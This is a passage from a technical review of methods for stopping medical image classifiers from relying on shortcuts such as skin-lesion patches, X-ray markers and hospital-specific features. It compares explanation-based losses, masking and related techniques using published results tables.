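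A simpler method is to show the model the relevant region by itself. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, adding training images that contained only the garment raised accuracy under randomised shortcuts by up to 4.8 points on average, three times the best gain from losses on the map. It worked best for the corner square and for strongly predictive backgrounds. It helped less with the colour cast, which was still present in the garment-only images.

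*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses an explanation loss but computes the explanation differently. The method divides an image into 50 regions and searches for those that preserve the prediction when kept and weaken it when removed. If the most important region lies outside the mask, training penalises its effect on the prediction. This would penalise the invented model's use of the shortcut. If setting an input to 0 counts as removing it, a region's score is the probability of disease when only that region remains, plus one minus the probability when only that region is missing. For a patient with s = z = +1, the shortcut scores 1.25 and the true sign scores 0.75.

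On two collections of everyday photographs and three types of network, their method had an average accuracy of 68.6%, compared with 66.9% for the 2017 gradient penalty. Blanking out the background at random, without an explanation loss, scored 67.6%, so part of the gain may come from having the masks. The test photographs were ordinary ones, without a planted change of shortcut, so the comparison did not test whether the models relied on a shortcut.

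Some shortcuts have no region to mask or replace. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) describes one in software that marks spoken English, which gives too much credit for longer answers. The length of an answer is not an input to the models, so it has no gradient to penalise. Gao and colleagues instead measured length separately and penalised its rank correlation with the models' marks. A similar penalty could in principle be applied to the sharpness of an X-ray, which software can also measure. The right target for the correlation is not always zero. Human examiners' marks had a correlation of 0.66 with word count, because better speakers tend to say more, and Gao and colleagues used that figure as their reference point.

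## Skin-lesion patches and chest X-ray backgrounds

The closest real equivalent of the grey square is a coloured patch in a photograph of a mole. In the large collection of these photographs published by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), about half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, similar to a sticking plaster, and none of the malignant ones do. A model can therefore recognise many benign lesions from the patch alone. Chest X-rays contain similar clues outside the lungs, such as letters and image borders. A mask can separate shortcuts like these from the evidence, so explanation losses should be more likely to work on these images than in most of medicine.

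### Coloured patches on skin

*Interpretations are useful* introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalisation, the method that reached 31.0% on the digits with inverted colours. It replaces the input gradient with a score for a whole region. For any chosen region, it splits the model's logit for a class into two parts:

logit = β + γ

β is the region's own contribution. γ is everything else, including effects that arise only when the region combines with its surroundings. The calculation runs forward through the network and keeps the two parts separate at every layer.

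Suppose a patch adds 3 to the input of one unit in the network and the surrounding skin subtracts 4. The total is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The unit's gradient with respect to the patch is zero, so a gradient penalty has nothing to reduce. Contextual decomposition assigns the patch 3, the unit's output if the patch were its only input, and assigns the skin −3. Training can then lower the patch's score, β. This matters because the same patch would activate the unit in an image where the skin subtracted only 1. The method scores all the patch's pixels together, so β also captures effects that need several pixels at once, such as an edge.

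The explanation loss is the absolute difference between the patch's score and a target, which is zero for a patch that should not count. Software found the patches by their unusual colour, so no doctor had to draw the masks. The researchers took a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained only its final layers on 21,654 skin images, 2,282 of them malignant. The table gives AUCs averaged over three runs.

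| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, leaving out patched images | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The new penalty did best, but by a small margin. Leaving the patched images out of training, which requires no explanation map, achieved half the gain on images without patches. The comparison with the gradient penalty is weak because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and kept them from searching widely for good settings.

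The AUC for all images is of almost no use for judging whether a model relies on the patches. It averages two comparisons of roughly equal weight, malignant lesions against benign ones without patches and against benign ones with patches. With the new penalty, the first is 0.89 and the average is 0.94, so the second must be about 0.99. The same calculation gives about 0.99 for ordinary training and 0.98 for the model that never saw a patch in training. Patched images are evidently easy to classify even without using the patch. Heo and colleagues suggest this is because these photographs show the lesion at a consistently smaller scale.

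*Interpretations are useful* also shows Grad-CAM maps with less heat on the patches, but only in example images. Its AUCs measure the model's performance on images without patches, which is indirect evidence about how much the model relies on them.

*Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) directly tested a model's reliance on patches in the ISIC images. The researchers trained the model for 997 passes through the data, then for one more pass with patch masks on 292 images, 1.5% of the training set. When they removed the patches from the test images, the original model classified benign lesions at random. The corrected model was more accurate than the original on these images but less accurate when the patches were present, as one would expect if the masks had reduced its reliance on patches.

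Less reliance on patches need not mean better diagnosis. Heo and colleagues retrained models on the ISIC images and reported accuracy, in per cent, for each group of lesions:

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 |
| Altered patches | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 |
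| Altered patches and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 |

The contextual decomposition penalty raised accuracy on unpatched benign lesions by 16 points but lowered it on cancers by 17, so the share of missed cancers rose from about 20% to 38%. A likely explanation is that the absence of a patch is also a clue. About 18% of unpatched lesions are malignant, compared with about 11% of all lesions. A model that stops using this clue will call fewer unpatched lesions malignant, including those that are. Accuracy averaged over the two unpatched groups was 67.8% with ordinary training and 67.2% with the penalty, so the penalty did not make the model better at telling unpatched benign lesions from cancers. Training on altered patches together with the gradient penalty did slightly better, at 70.0%.

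Heo and colleagues say contextual decomposition may have given a disappointing result because their network was small and had not been pretrained on photographs. Still, *Interpretations are useful* used a larger network and found an AUC gain of only 0.02 on unpatched lesions. Friedrich and colleagues compared six correction methods on another version of the ISIC data, and none raised test accuracy above the 88.4% achieved by ordinary training.

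They also found that contextual decomposition raised accuracy on the decoy digits by 18.2 percentage points with correct masks and by 17.8 with arbitrary ones, so most of the gain evidently did not depend on the masks marking the shortcut. On the skin images, after the gradient penalty had discouraged use of the patches, heat maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which may be another shortcut.

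### Suppressing the background of a chest X-ray

The best evidence for explanation training in medicine comes from Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*. Their model, ISNet, is an ordinary classifier that they train to keep the background of its explanation maps cold. The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score for one class and shares it out backwards through the network:

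Rⱼ = Σₖ (wⱼₖ · aⱼ / zₖ) · Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the value of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight that connects it to unit k in the next layer, and zₖ is the total input to unit k. Each unit passes its relevance R back to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If the lungs contribute 6 to a unit and a corner marker contributes −2, the total is 4. A relevance of 4 at that unit is then split into 6 for the lungs and −2 for the marker. In practice, a small constant added to zₖ keeps the division stable and reduces noise.

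The loss uses absolute values, so it penalises the marker's influence whether the marker raises or lowers the score. It also covers the maps for every class. Otherwise, a marker typical of COVID-19 images could still lead to a COVID-19 diagnosis by lowering the scores for "normal" and "pneumonia" without changing the COVID-19 score.

Training then divides the background relevance by the average relevance inside the lungs and combines the results into a single number, r. The spots with the highest relevance get extra weight, so a small marker is less likely to be averaged out by a large background with little relevance. With the usual settings, the penalty is ln(1 + r), which is 0.69 when r is 1 and 0.10 when r is 0.1. The division prevents the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking relevance everywhere, and a second term keeps the total relevance inside the lungs within a normal range.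 The masks came from software that outlines lungs, and the finished classifier doesn't need them.

*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains that reducing the relevance that reaches the background should also reduce the background's influence on the output, because relevance follows the influence of each unit on the next.

To test this, Bassi and colleagues added a triangle, circle or square to the background of each training image to indicate its class. They tested the models on images with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with shapes that indicated the wrong class. They also trained models without the shapes and tested them on X-rays from hospitals and cities that had not supplied training images. All columns except the last give the F1 score averaged over classes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most cases of a class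 and raises few false alarms.

| Model | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes | Outside data, COVID-19 | Outside data, tuberculosis (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 | 0.546 | 0.576 |
| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Background deleted | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 | 0.645 | 0.667 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 | 0.550 | 0.728 |
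| Grad-CAM loss | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 | 0.466 | 0.676 |

Changing the shapes but not the lungs measures how much a model relies on the shapes. The ordinary model and ISNet scored the same when the shapes matched those in training, so a conventional test would not have distinguished them. When the shapes were misleading, the ordinary model's score fell by three quarters, while ISNet's did not fall. ISNet was just as stable on photographs of dogs and faces.

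The Grad-CAM loss was much less successful. On the dog photographs, the model trained with it scored 0.935 with the usual shapes but 0.100 with misleading ones, nearly as large a drop as the ordinary model's, from 0.926 to 0.071. Bassi and colleagues explain that this kind of training can produce Grad-CAM maps with a clean background even though the background still influences the output.

Changing the shapes hardly affected the X-ray model trained with the gradient penalty, but its diagnoses were poor throughout. Input gradients are noisy in deep networks, which makes them hard to train against. The researchers also tested a version of ISNet that kept its loss but replaced its maps with ones that multiply each pixel by its gradient. This version resisted the shapes in the dog photographs with a 19-layer network, but in the X-ray experiment, with a 121-layer network, it scored only 0.542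 with the usual shapes and 0.417 with misleading ones.

The outside data tested the models under distribution shift. The COVID-19 training images mixed collections from different places, as did those for the detector that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt. For tuberculosis, all the positive training images came from one database and all the healthy ones from another. ISNet had one of the lower tuberculosis F1 scores on data like its training set (0.974, against more than 0.985 for several other models), but the best score on outside data. This pattern is consistent with ISNet relying less on a shortcut.

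The row for deleted backgrounds complicates this explanation. That system outlines the lungs and erases everything else before the image reaches the classifier, so the classifier cannot use anything outside the outline. It still did worse than ISNet on both diseases, which suggests that reliance on the background was not the only difficulty. Bassi and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned from the shape of the outline. It also needed the background erased at test time, and without that step its COVID-19 score fell from 0.645 to 0.217.

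ISNet's results come from datasets in which the background was an especially strong clue. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) found that methods for restricting a model to abnormal regions, including the gradient penalty, did no better than ordinary training at classifying medical images. A mask around a lesion excludes much more of the image than a mask around both lungs, and some of that excluded area may be useful for diagnosis.

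### Adversarial training on lung masks

Batchuluun and colleagues used a second network to make heat maps resemble lung masks. Their introduction says they will alter the area around the lungs and check whether the diagnosis changes, but instead of that test they report only how well the heat maps align with the masks. For a standard 121-layer network, the share of heat outside the mask fell from 32.5% to 27.0%. The F1 score rose from 0.898 to 0.926, and the share of diagnoses that changed when the image was rotated fell from 11.8% to 9.8%.

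The way the researchers balanced the classes makes the last two results hard to interpret. They wanted 5,000 images of each class but had only 3,616 of COVID-19 and 1,345 of viral pneumonia, so they added copies that they had flipped, rotated by 20 degrees, brightened or blurred. The other two classes needed no copies, so artificial rotation and blur occurred only in COVID-19 and viral pneumonia, which gave the model a new shortcut. A lung mask cannot exclude this shortcut, because the alterations affect the lungs as much as the frame. They also undermine rotation as a test of stability, because rotation had become a clue to the diagnosis. Finally, the researchers split the images into training and test sets after making the copies, so versions of the same X-ray could have ended up in both.

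In the misclassified examples, the heatmap sometimes highlighted only a small part of the lung and missed other important areas. The researchers acknowledge that a lung mask doesn't mark the disease itself, and they had no test data from outside the collection.

Their follow-up, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), drops the second network. It penalises the heat map only when more heat falls outside the lungs than inside. On the earlier study's figures, the average image would have incurred no penalty even before any correction.

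The new method also edits the images during training. It blacks out everything except the lungs, then blurs the lungs, shuffles square pieces of them or halves their brightness. The loss is large if one of these edits lowers the score much more than the others do, so it penalizes uneven reliance on texture, shape and brightness inside the lungs. It doesn't penalize reliance on the background, because all three edits black out the background and the effect cancels out when the loss compares them. The F1 score rose from 0.899 to 0.931, again on the same collection.

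### Training on the location itself

If doctors have marked the disease, a model can learn to predict the marked area directly. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) studies this approach for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest cavity. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung and miss patients who still need one.

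When the only label is for the whole image, the chest tube and the trapped air are equally good clues, because both occur in images marked "pneumothorax". An outline of the trapped air gives every pixel its own label. Tube pixels outside the outline then count as negative examples even though the patient has the disease, so the tube predicts the labels less well. A box has a weaker effect because it may also include healthy tissue and part of the tube.

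Saab and colleagues measured a "robust" AUC, meant to show how well a model does when the shortcut no longer helps. For pneumothorax it was 0.46 with image labels, 0.72 with boxes and 0.82 with outlines. For melanoma, a type of skin cancer, it was 0.73 with outlines and worse than chance with image labels. These are large improvements in the cases that matter, but like the results on skin images without patches, they are indirect evidence of how much a model relies on the shortcut. Digitally removing the tubes would test this more directly.

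This approach avoids one weakness of an explanation loss because the predicted area is the model's answer, and that area cannot improve while the answer still depends on something else. That advantage disappears if the model produces an outline and a diagnosis as separate outputs. Bassi and colleagues tested such a network, which outlined the lungs and classified the X-ray. Its diagnostic score fell from 0.667 with the usual shapes to 0.156 with misleading ones. Even when a model diagnoses from its predicted outline, whether it draws one could depend on a distant tube, although the negative labels on the tube make this less likely.

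The main drawback of training on outlines is the time doctors spend drawing them. Saab and colleagues estimate that a label takes one click, a box takes a few and an outline takes about a hundred. When few training images were available, methods that also learn from unlabelled images and from similarities between pixels raised the robust AUC by 0.05. An explanation loss needs annotations too, so a developer with good lesion outlines should at least compare it with direct training on the outlines. ISNet has an advantage when only lung masks are available, because software can draw those.

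### An attention head that follows corner text

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a transformer's individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads, each with its own attention weights. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 heads of a common model and found one that attended heavily to the top-left corner of chest X-rays, where hospital software often prints text. In one image, a single patch there received 34.6% of the head's attention, compared with the 0.5% it would have received if attention were spread evenly. In 123 of 200 X-rays, the corner received more than twice as much attention as the centre.

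They then edited the corner to see whether the text was the cause. Covering it with a grey square didn't work because the square itself attracted attention, so they used inpainting, which fills an area with texture that resembles its surroundings. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. In the 123 affected images, attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average, and it barely changed in the others. This is good evidence that the corner's contents drive the head's attention.

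A head's attention to text in an image doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on the text. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the head in a model trained to diagnose chest X-rays, the diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. When they switched off three suspect heads, it changed in 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other parts of the network also carry the shortcut, so tests of a model's outputs cannot detect it. But the results would be the same if the head had little effect on the diagnosis.

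The second explanation is plausible because the head was found in a model trained on everyday photographs, before the model had learned anything about X-rays or disease. A head that responds to strong contrast would pick out both printed text and grey squares. Further training on 200 X-rays left the share of affected images almost unchanged, at 62.5%, but 200 images are too few to show what training on a hospital archive would do. It would be more informative to use the inpainted images to count how many diagnoses change when the text is removed.

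### Shortcuts inside the mask

The successes above depend on the shortcut lying outside the mask. ISNet's background loss does not penalise attention to a chest tube that crosses the lungs. It could even encourage the model to use the tube, because suppressing a corner marker makes any remaining shortcut more useful. Shortcuts that affect the whole image, such as sharpness, are also present inside any mask. Even with the background suppressed, ISNet's F1 score for tuberculosis fell from 0.974 on familiar data to 0.738 on outside data. Shortcuts within the lungs may explain some of this gap, and so may differences between the patients.

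A tighter mask helps only if the shortcut and the disease occupy different pixels. Saab and colleagues assume they do in their mathematical analysis, but note that tubes overlap slightly with pneumothorax in practice. Where they overlap, an outline of the pneumothorax marks the tube's pixels as disease.

One alternative is to penalise a concept instead of a region. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) look for a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to an unwanted concept, then penalise the square of its effect on the output. If a model's score were 2 × disease + 3 × tube, the penalty on the tube would be 3² = 9, wherever the tube appeared in the image. The network could still represent the tube, as long as the score did not depend on it.

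On a set of chest X-rays with a strong shortcut, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group of images to its ceiling. But the method has to identify the right concept, and it trains the network against the same internal signal meant to detect that concept. Fel and colleagues found that the concept can move to a direction the original detector misses, or take a form that no simple detector can find. In most of their experiments, a newly trained detector could find it again.

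## Chest X-rays with disease tied to hospital or camera view

If a shortcut lies inside the annotation mask or affects the whole image, a model's explanation maps can improve without its diagnoses improving at a new hospital. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) measured both diagnostic performance and how well the maps aligned with the masks, expecting the two to improve together. They did on a toy task, but on one of two chest X-ray tasks, the method with the best diagnoses had some of the worst-aligned maps.

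### Reversing the link between training and testing

The hospital task was to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in images from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Of the diseased patients, 90% came from PadChest in the training set of 5,542 images, but 90% came from NIH in the validation and test sets of 2,770 images each. Every set was split evenly between diseased and healthy patients and between the two hospitals' images, so most of the healthy training images came from NIH.

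A model that relies on recognising the hospital will therefore do well in training but badly in testing. If it gave every PadChest image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score, its AUC would be 0.90 on data like the training set and 0.10 on the test set, counting ties as half.

The view task was to detect pneumonia in a dataset from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). In a posteroanterior view, X-rays pass through the patient from back to front, and in an anteroposterior view, from front to back. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* notes that patients too ill to stand need a portable machine, which produces anteroposterior images, so the view can indicate how ill someone is. Viviano and colleagues exaggerated this link. In the 2,696 training images, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, and in the validation and test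 sets, 90% had the other.

They also built a version of each dataset without the link, to see what the methods cost when there is no shortcut to remove.

For the hospital task, the mask was a circle that cut off the edges of the image, because earlier models trained on X-rays from these two hospitals had often relied on the patient's shoulder. For the view task, the mask was the doctors' boxes around the pneumonia.

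### Five ways to discourage use of the background

All the models used the same 18-layer convolutional network. Two of the methods, GradMask and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, penalise input gradients outside the mask. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, so it still applies to images where the model gives both classes similar probabilities. The gradient penalty almost disappears on those images.

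ActDiff works on the network's internal features instead:

total loss = classification loss + λ × ‖ f(x) − f(x′) ‖

Here x is the original image and x′ is a copy with the pixels outside the mask randomly shuffled. The function f gives the list of numbers the network computes just before its decision, and the bars denote the distance between the two lists. If the original produces (2, 5) and the copy produces (2, 1), the distance is 4, and training pushes the second number to depend less on how the background is arranged.

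The adversarial method has the same aim but uses a second network. This network learns to distinguish the features of intact images from those of shuffled copies, while the classifier learns to make them indistinguishable. Masked training, the simplest method, trains an ordinary classifier on the shuffled copies with no extra loss and tests it on intact images.

Viviano and colleagues computed input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion maps for every model. Occlusion blanks out one cell of a 15 × 15 grid at a time and records how much the output changes, so it comes closest of the three to measuring what the model relies on. To score alignment, they labeled the highest-valued pixels in each map as hot, taking as many as the mask contained, and computed the IoU between the hot pixels and the mask. Because the two areas are equal, an IoU of 0.33 means that about half of the hot pixels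 lie inside the mask, and 0.05 means that about a tenth do.

### A toy task where alignment and AUC rise together

Each toy image contained one or two crosses, and the label was the number of crosses. A small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the correct label in training and the wrong label in testing. After ordinary training on 500 images, the test AUC was 0, so the model had relied only on the box.

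Models trained with ActDiff, the adversarial method or masked training learned to count the crosses. Training with the two gradient methods was unstable and never reached the best scores, but it stopped the model from following the box. Across individual runs, a higher IoU went with a higher AUC, as the researchers had expected.

This task has the same advantages as the one with the grey square on the digits, since the shortcut is in a known place well away from the evidence. Even so, masked training was a partial exception, because its models counted the crosses correctly while their maps still showed heat on the box.

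### Disease tied to the hospital

The table gives averages over ten runs. The last column is the AUC on the version of the data without the link.

| Method | AUC | IoU, input gradient | IoU, integrated gradients | IoU, occlusion | AUC without link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
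| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

The link lowered the ordinary model's AUC by 0.23, and no method recovered more than a third of that loss. ActDiff and GradMask greatly improved the maps and slightly improved the diagnoses. Masked training improved the diagnoses most but did not consistently improve alignment, and its maps showed even more heat on the shoulders than the ordinary model's.

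Heat on the shoulders may be fairly harmless in that case. A model trained on shuffled backgrounds can't learn which hospital's shoulders go with disease. The map shows that its output can still change when the shoulders change, but there is no reason for the change to favour the wrong diagnosis. This would also explain why masked training varied so much between runs (standard deviation 0.09), since each run would respond to the shoulders in its own arbitrary way.

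The hospital task is weaker evidence against alignment than the paper's title suggests. Across the six rows, the correlation between AUC and the IoU for integrated gradients is about 0.5. Six points are very weak evidence, but the two methods that clearly improved the maps both raised the AUC. The gains were small, and ActDiff's advantage of 0.03 is less than twice its standard error.

### Disease tied to the view

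| Method | AUC | IoU, input gradient | IoU, integrated gradients | IoU, occlusion | AUC without link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Masked training | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

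The ordinary model's AUC of 0.20 is close to the 0.10 of a model that recognises only the view. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, but all three of its maps overlapped less with the pneumonia. With integrated gradients, the share of highlighted pixels inside the boxes marking the pneumonia fell from about 10% to about 4%.

GradMask had the best alignment on input gradients, but its AUC was only at chance (about 0.5), though this is still a large improvement on 0.20. Either GradMask stopped the model from using the camera view without getting it to recognise pneumonia, or the model used both the view and signs of pneumonia, and their effects cancelled out. We can't tell from the map which happened, and the model would be no use to a patient in either case.

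Several methods lowered performance when disease wasn't tied to hospital or camera view. On the view data without that link, masked training's AUC fell to chance, ActDiff's fell by 0.16, and the adversarial method's fell by 0.11, while GradMask and the gradient penalty lost almost nothing. On the hospital data without the link, GradMask improved alignment (IoU) on all three maps but raised the AUC by only 0.01.

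Hiding the background also lowered performance in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), which compared original X-rays with versions that kept only the lungs and a margin around them. The best classifier used the original images. A tight mask lowered the average F1 score for both networks, and a looser mask lowered it less.

### How much depended on tuning

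A search procedure set each method's λ to a value between 0.0001 and 10. For the gradient penalty, it set λ to 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, in both linked tasks. Ross and colleagues usually used 1,000. The scores of 0.57 and 0.21 therefore come from models with almost no penalty, so they are a weak test of the method. In a smaller follow-up with λ at 1, the gradient penalty still scored slightly below ordinary training on both tasks.

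On the view task, when the researchers allowed ActDiff much smaller penalty weights, the search chose a λ of about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was 0.71, slightly better than before. They suspect that even a tiny weight has a strong effect when the masks are small. I doubt that a penalty of this size did anything. The learning rate was also several hundred times lower than for ordinary training, and ActDiff passes shuffled copies through the network as well as intact images. Either difference could explain the result. This weakens the case for ActDiff as a remedy more than it weakens the finding about maps, because the model that scored 0.68 still combined better diagnoses with worse alignment, whatever the cause.

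The search also chose settings by performance on validation data in which the link was already reversed, and a hospital would usually not have such data. Viviano and colleagues repeated the experiment with validation data that had the same link as the training data. They set λ to 1 for every method that used it and kept the other settings from the original search. In the hospital task, masked training scored 0.78 on the test set and GradMask 0.74, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. GradMask's gain therefore did not need a λ tuned on the reversed link, but the learning rates for both methods still came from the original search. In the view task, no method scored above 0.43, and ActDiff, at 0.33, did worse than ordinary training at 0.37. Ordinary training had a validation AUC of 0.92, so a developer would not have seen the problem in the validation results.

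They advise choosing the settings on data from a different environment. The developer needs to know only that many background conditions probably differ there, not exactly which ones.

### Whether the shortcut has a location

Viviano and colleagues infer that the cause of poor generalisation "may not always be spatially defined". Their results fit this inference, but they also fit less interesting explanations. The maps might misrepresent the models, or the shortcut might be inside the mask. The researchers themselves suggest that a filter a network builds from patterns inside the mask can also respond to similar patterns outside it.

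The masks were also crude. A circle that excludes the shoulders contains the spine and much else besides the heart, so "aligned" in the hospital task means little more than "not at the edges". In the view task, most of the hottest pixels lay outside the boxes under every method, and IoU often differed by only a few hundredths. The datasets were small and the shifts were extreme. The researchers say they cannot draw strong conclusions about the absence of a relationship from these experiments alone.

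For the view task, though, the inference is plausible on other grounds. Changing the direction of the X-rays changes the whole picture. When Viviano and colleagues averaged the training images, the diseased and healthy groups differed strongly in the lungs, shoulders and torso, so no box around the pneumonia could have excluded the difference.

The best evidence that hospitals leave a mark on the whole image comes from Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to say which of four public datasets an X-ray came from, including the two in Viviano and colleagues' hospital task. They gave all the images the same size, file format and compression, and removed as much as they could:

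| What remained of the image | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Crop around the lungs, top corners blacked out | 0.99 |
| Lungs, heart and nearby vessels only | 0.99 |
| Outlines of the organs | 0.89 |
| Crop, with all pixels shuffled | 0.63 |
| Lungs, heart and nearby vessels, with all pixels shuffled | 0.58 |

The network scored 0.58, more than twice the roughly 0.25 expected from random guessing. Shuffling an image destroys its anatomy but keeps its brightness values. Shuffling the lungs and heart also leaves a clue to how much of the image they fill, so the 0.58 is not due to brightness alone. ActDiff and masked training shuffle the background outside the mask but keep its brightness values, so they would leave part of this signal in place.

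In Dack and Dai's Grad-CAM maps for the crops and the isolated organs, the heat fell mainly on the lungs. A reader who checked whether the heat was in the right place would have approved of these networks, even though they had learned only to identify the dataset and nothing about disease.

*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* had found a weaker version of this effect. Isolating the lungs lowered the F1 score for identifying an image's source from 0.93 to 0.78, but the score for RSNA images was still 0.91. So a mask can remove some of the features that identify a hospital. However, most COVID-19 images in that dataset came from one source and most normal ones from another, so the classifier may still have been identifying sources partly by signs of disease.

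A diagnostic model may not rely on the hospital even if a network can identify it from the X-ray. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with patients' sex in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They trained two models to detect fluid around the lungs, one on data in which sex almost determined the label and the other on balanced data. A simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from either model's internal features about equally well (AUCs of 0.92 and 0.91). But only the model trained on the skewed data did much worse on patients who didn't fit the pattern in that data.

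### Alignment and performance between real hospitals

Viviano and colleagues created their shifts by selecting images. Later studies moved models between hospitals without selecting images this way, and they also find that attention to the right region predicts performance poorly.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained models on images from one hospital (PadChest) and tested them on images from another (NIH). On PadChest images, models trained on full images did better when the lungs were removed than when only the lungs were left. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found only 2 of 35 conditions, so the models were evidently using something a doctor would not.

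The obvious remedy is to train on the lungs alone. The table gives AUCs on full NIH images.

| Trained on | Cardiomegaly | Effusion | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| A box around the lungs | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lungs only | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Everything except the lungs | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Restricting the model to the lungs helped with pneumothorax but hurt with the other two conditions, and also with pneumonia and atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the restricted models, which never saw a full image in training, and a lung mask excludes most of the heart, which a doctor would check for cardiomegaly. Still, the models trained on full images transferred better in four of the five conditions, even though they relied heavily on the wrong regions.

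The study by Chapagai and colleagues allows a similar check on ordinary models. For their convolutional network, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the doctors' annotation in 48.7% of cases at NIH, 54.1% at Stanford and 32.7% in Hanoi. On the findings each hospital shared with NIH, the average AUC was 0.824 at Stanford compared with 0.857 at NIH, and 0.893 in Hanoi compared with 0.829 at NIH. Alignment and AUC moved in opposite directions both times. This does not show that worse maps help, because the hospitals had different mixes of annotated findings and Hanoi had cleaner labels than NIH. But a developer who used the maps to predict where the model would diagnose well would have chosen the wrong site.

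Some evidence does support training on maps. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trained classifiers to align their maps with image regions that a second, trainable component had identified as relevant. They reached 96.6% accuracy when trained on one collection of everyday photographs and tested on another, compared with 91.9% for the strongest rival. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) also reports good results on most pairs of training and test data, though it warns that noisy maps can occasionally strengthen spurious correlations. Both papers attribute the gains to features that hold up across datasets. These results, like ISNet's on outside X-rays, are good reason to think training on maps can help. But they don't show that the trained model with the best map will transfer best, which someone choosing between products would need to know.

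Achara and colleagues found a more promising use for maps. They divided each X-ray into regions and ranked the regions by average heat across the whole test set. They did this for the suspect model, a model trained to predict the patient's sex, and a reference model trained on balanced data. Then they measured how similarly the suspect model and the sex model ranked the regions, after controlling for the reference model's ranking. For the chest X-ray models trained on skewed data, this partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, and it fell towards zero as they added training images that countered the skew.

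So maps can contain information about a shortcut even when it is spread across the image, as the researchers believe it was here. The method tests whether a model's maps resemble those of a model built to use the shortcut. It doesn't use a doctor's mask, but someone has to suspect the right shortcut and have labels for it.

### Breaking the link without a mask

Someone with those labels can also target the shortcut directly. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same design as Viviano and colleagues, with fluid around the lungs as the disease and both sex and age linked to it at 90%. The method splits the network's features into separate parts for disease, sex and age, and penalises any information that the disease part shares with the others. The paper compares this with resampling the training data so that under-represented groups appear more often. The table shows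 accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Same link as in training | Link reversed | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.6 | 42.6 | 64.0 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 70.3 | 76.4 |
| MIMM-X | 86.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 |

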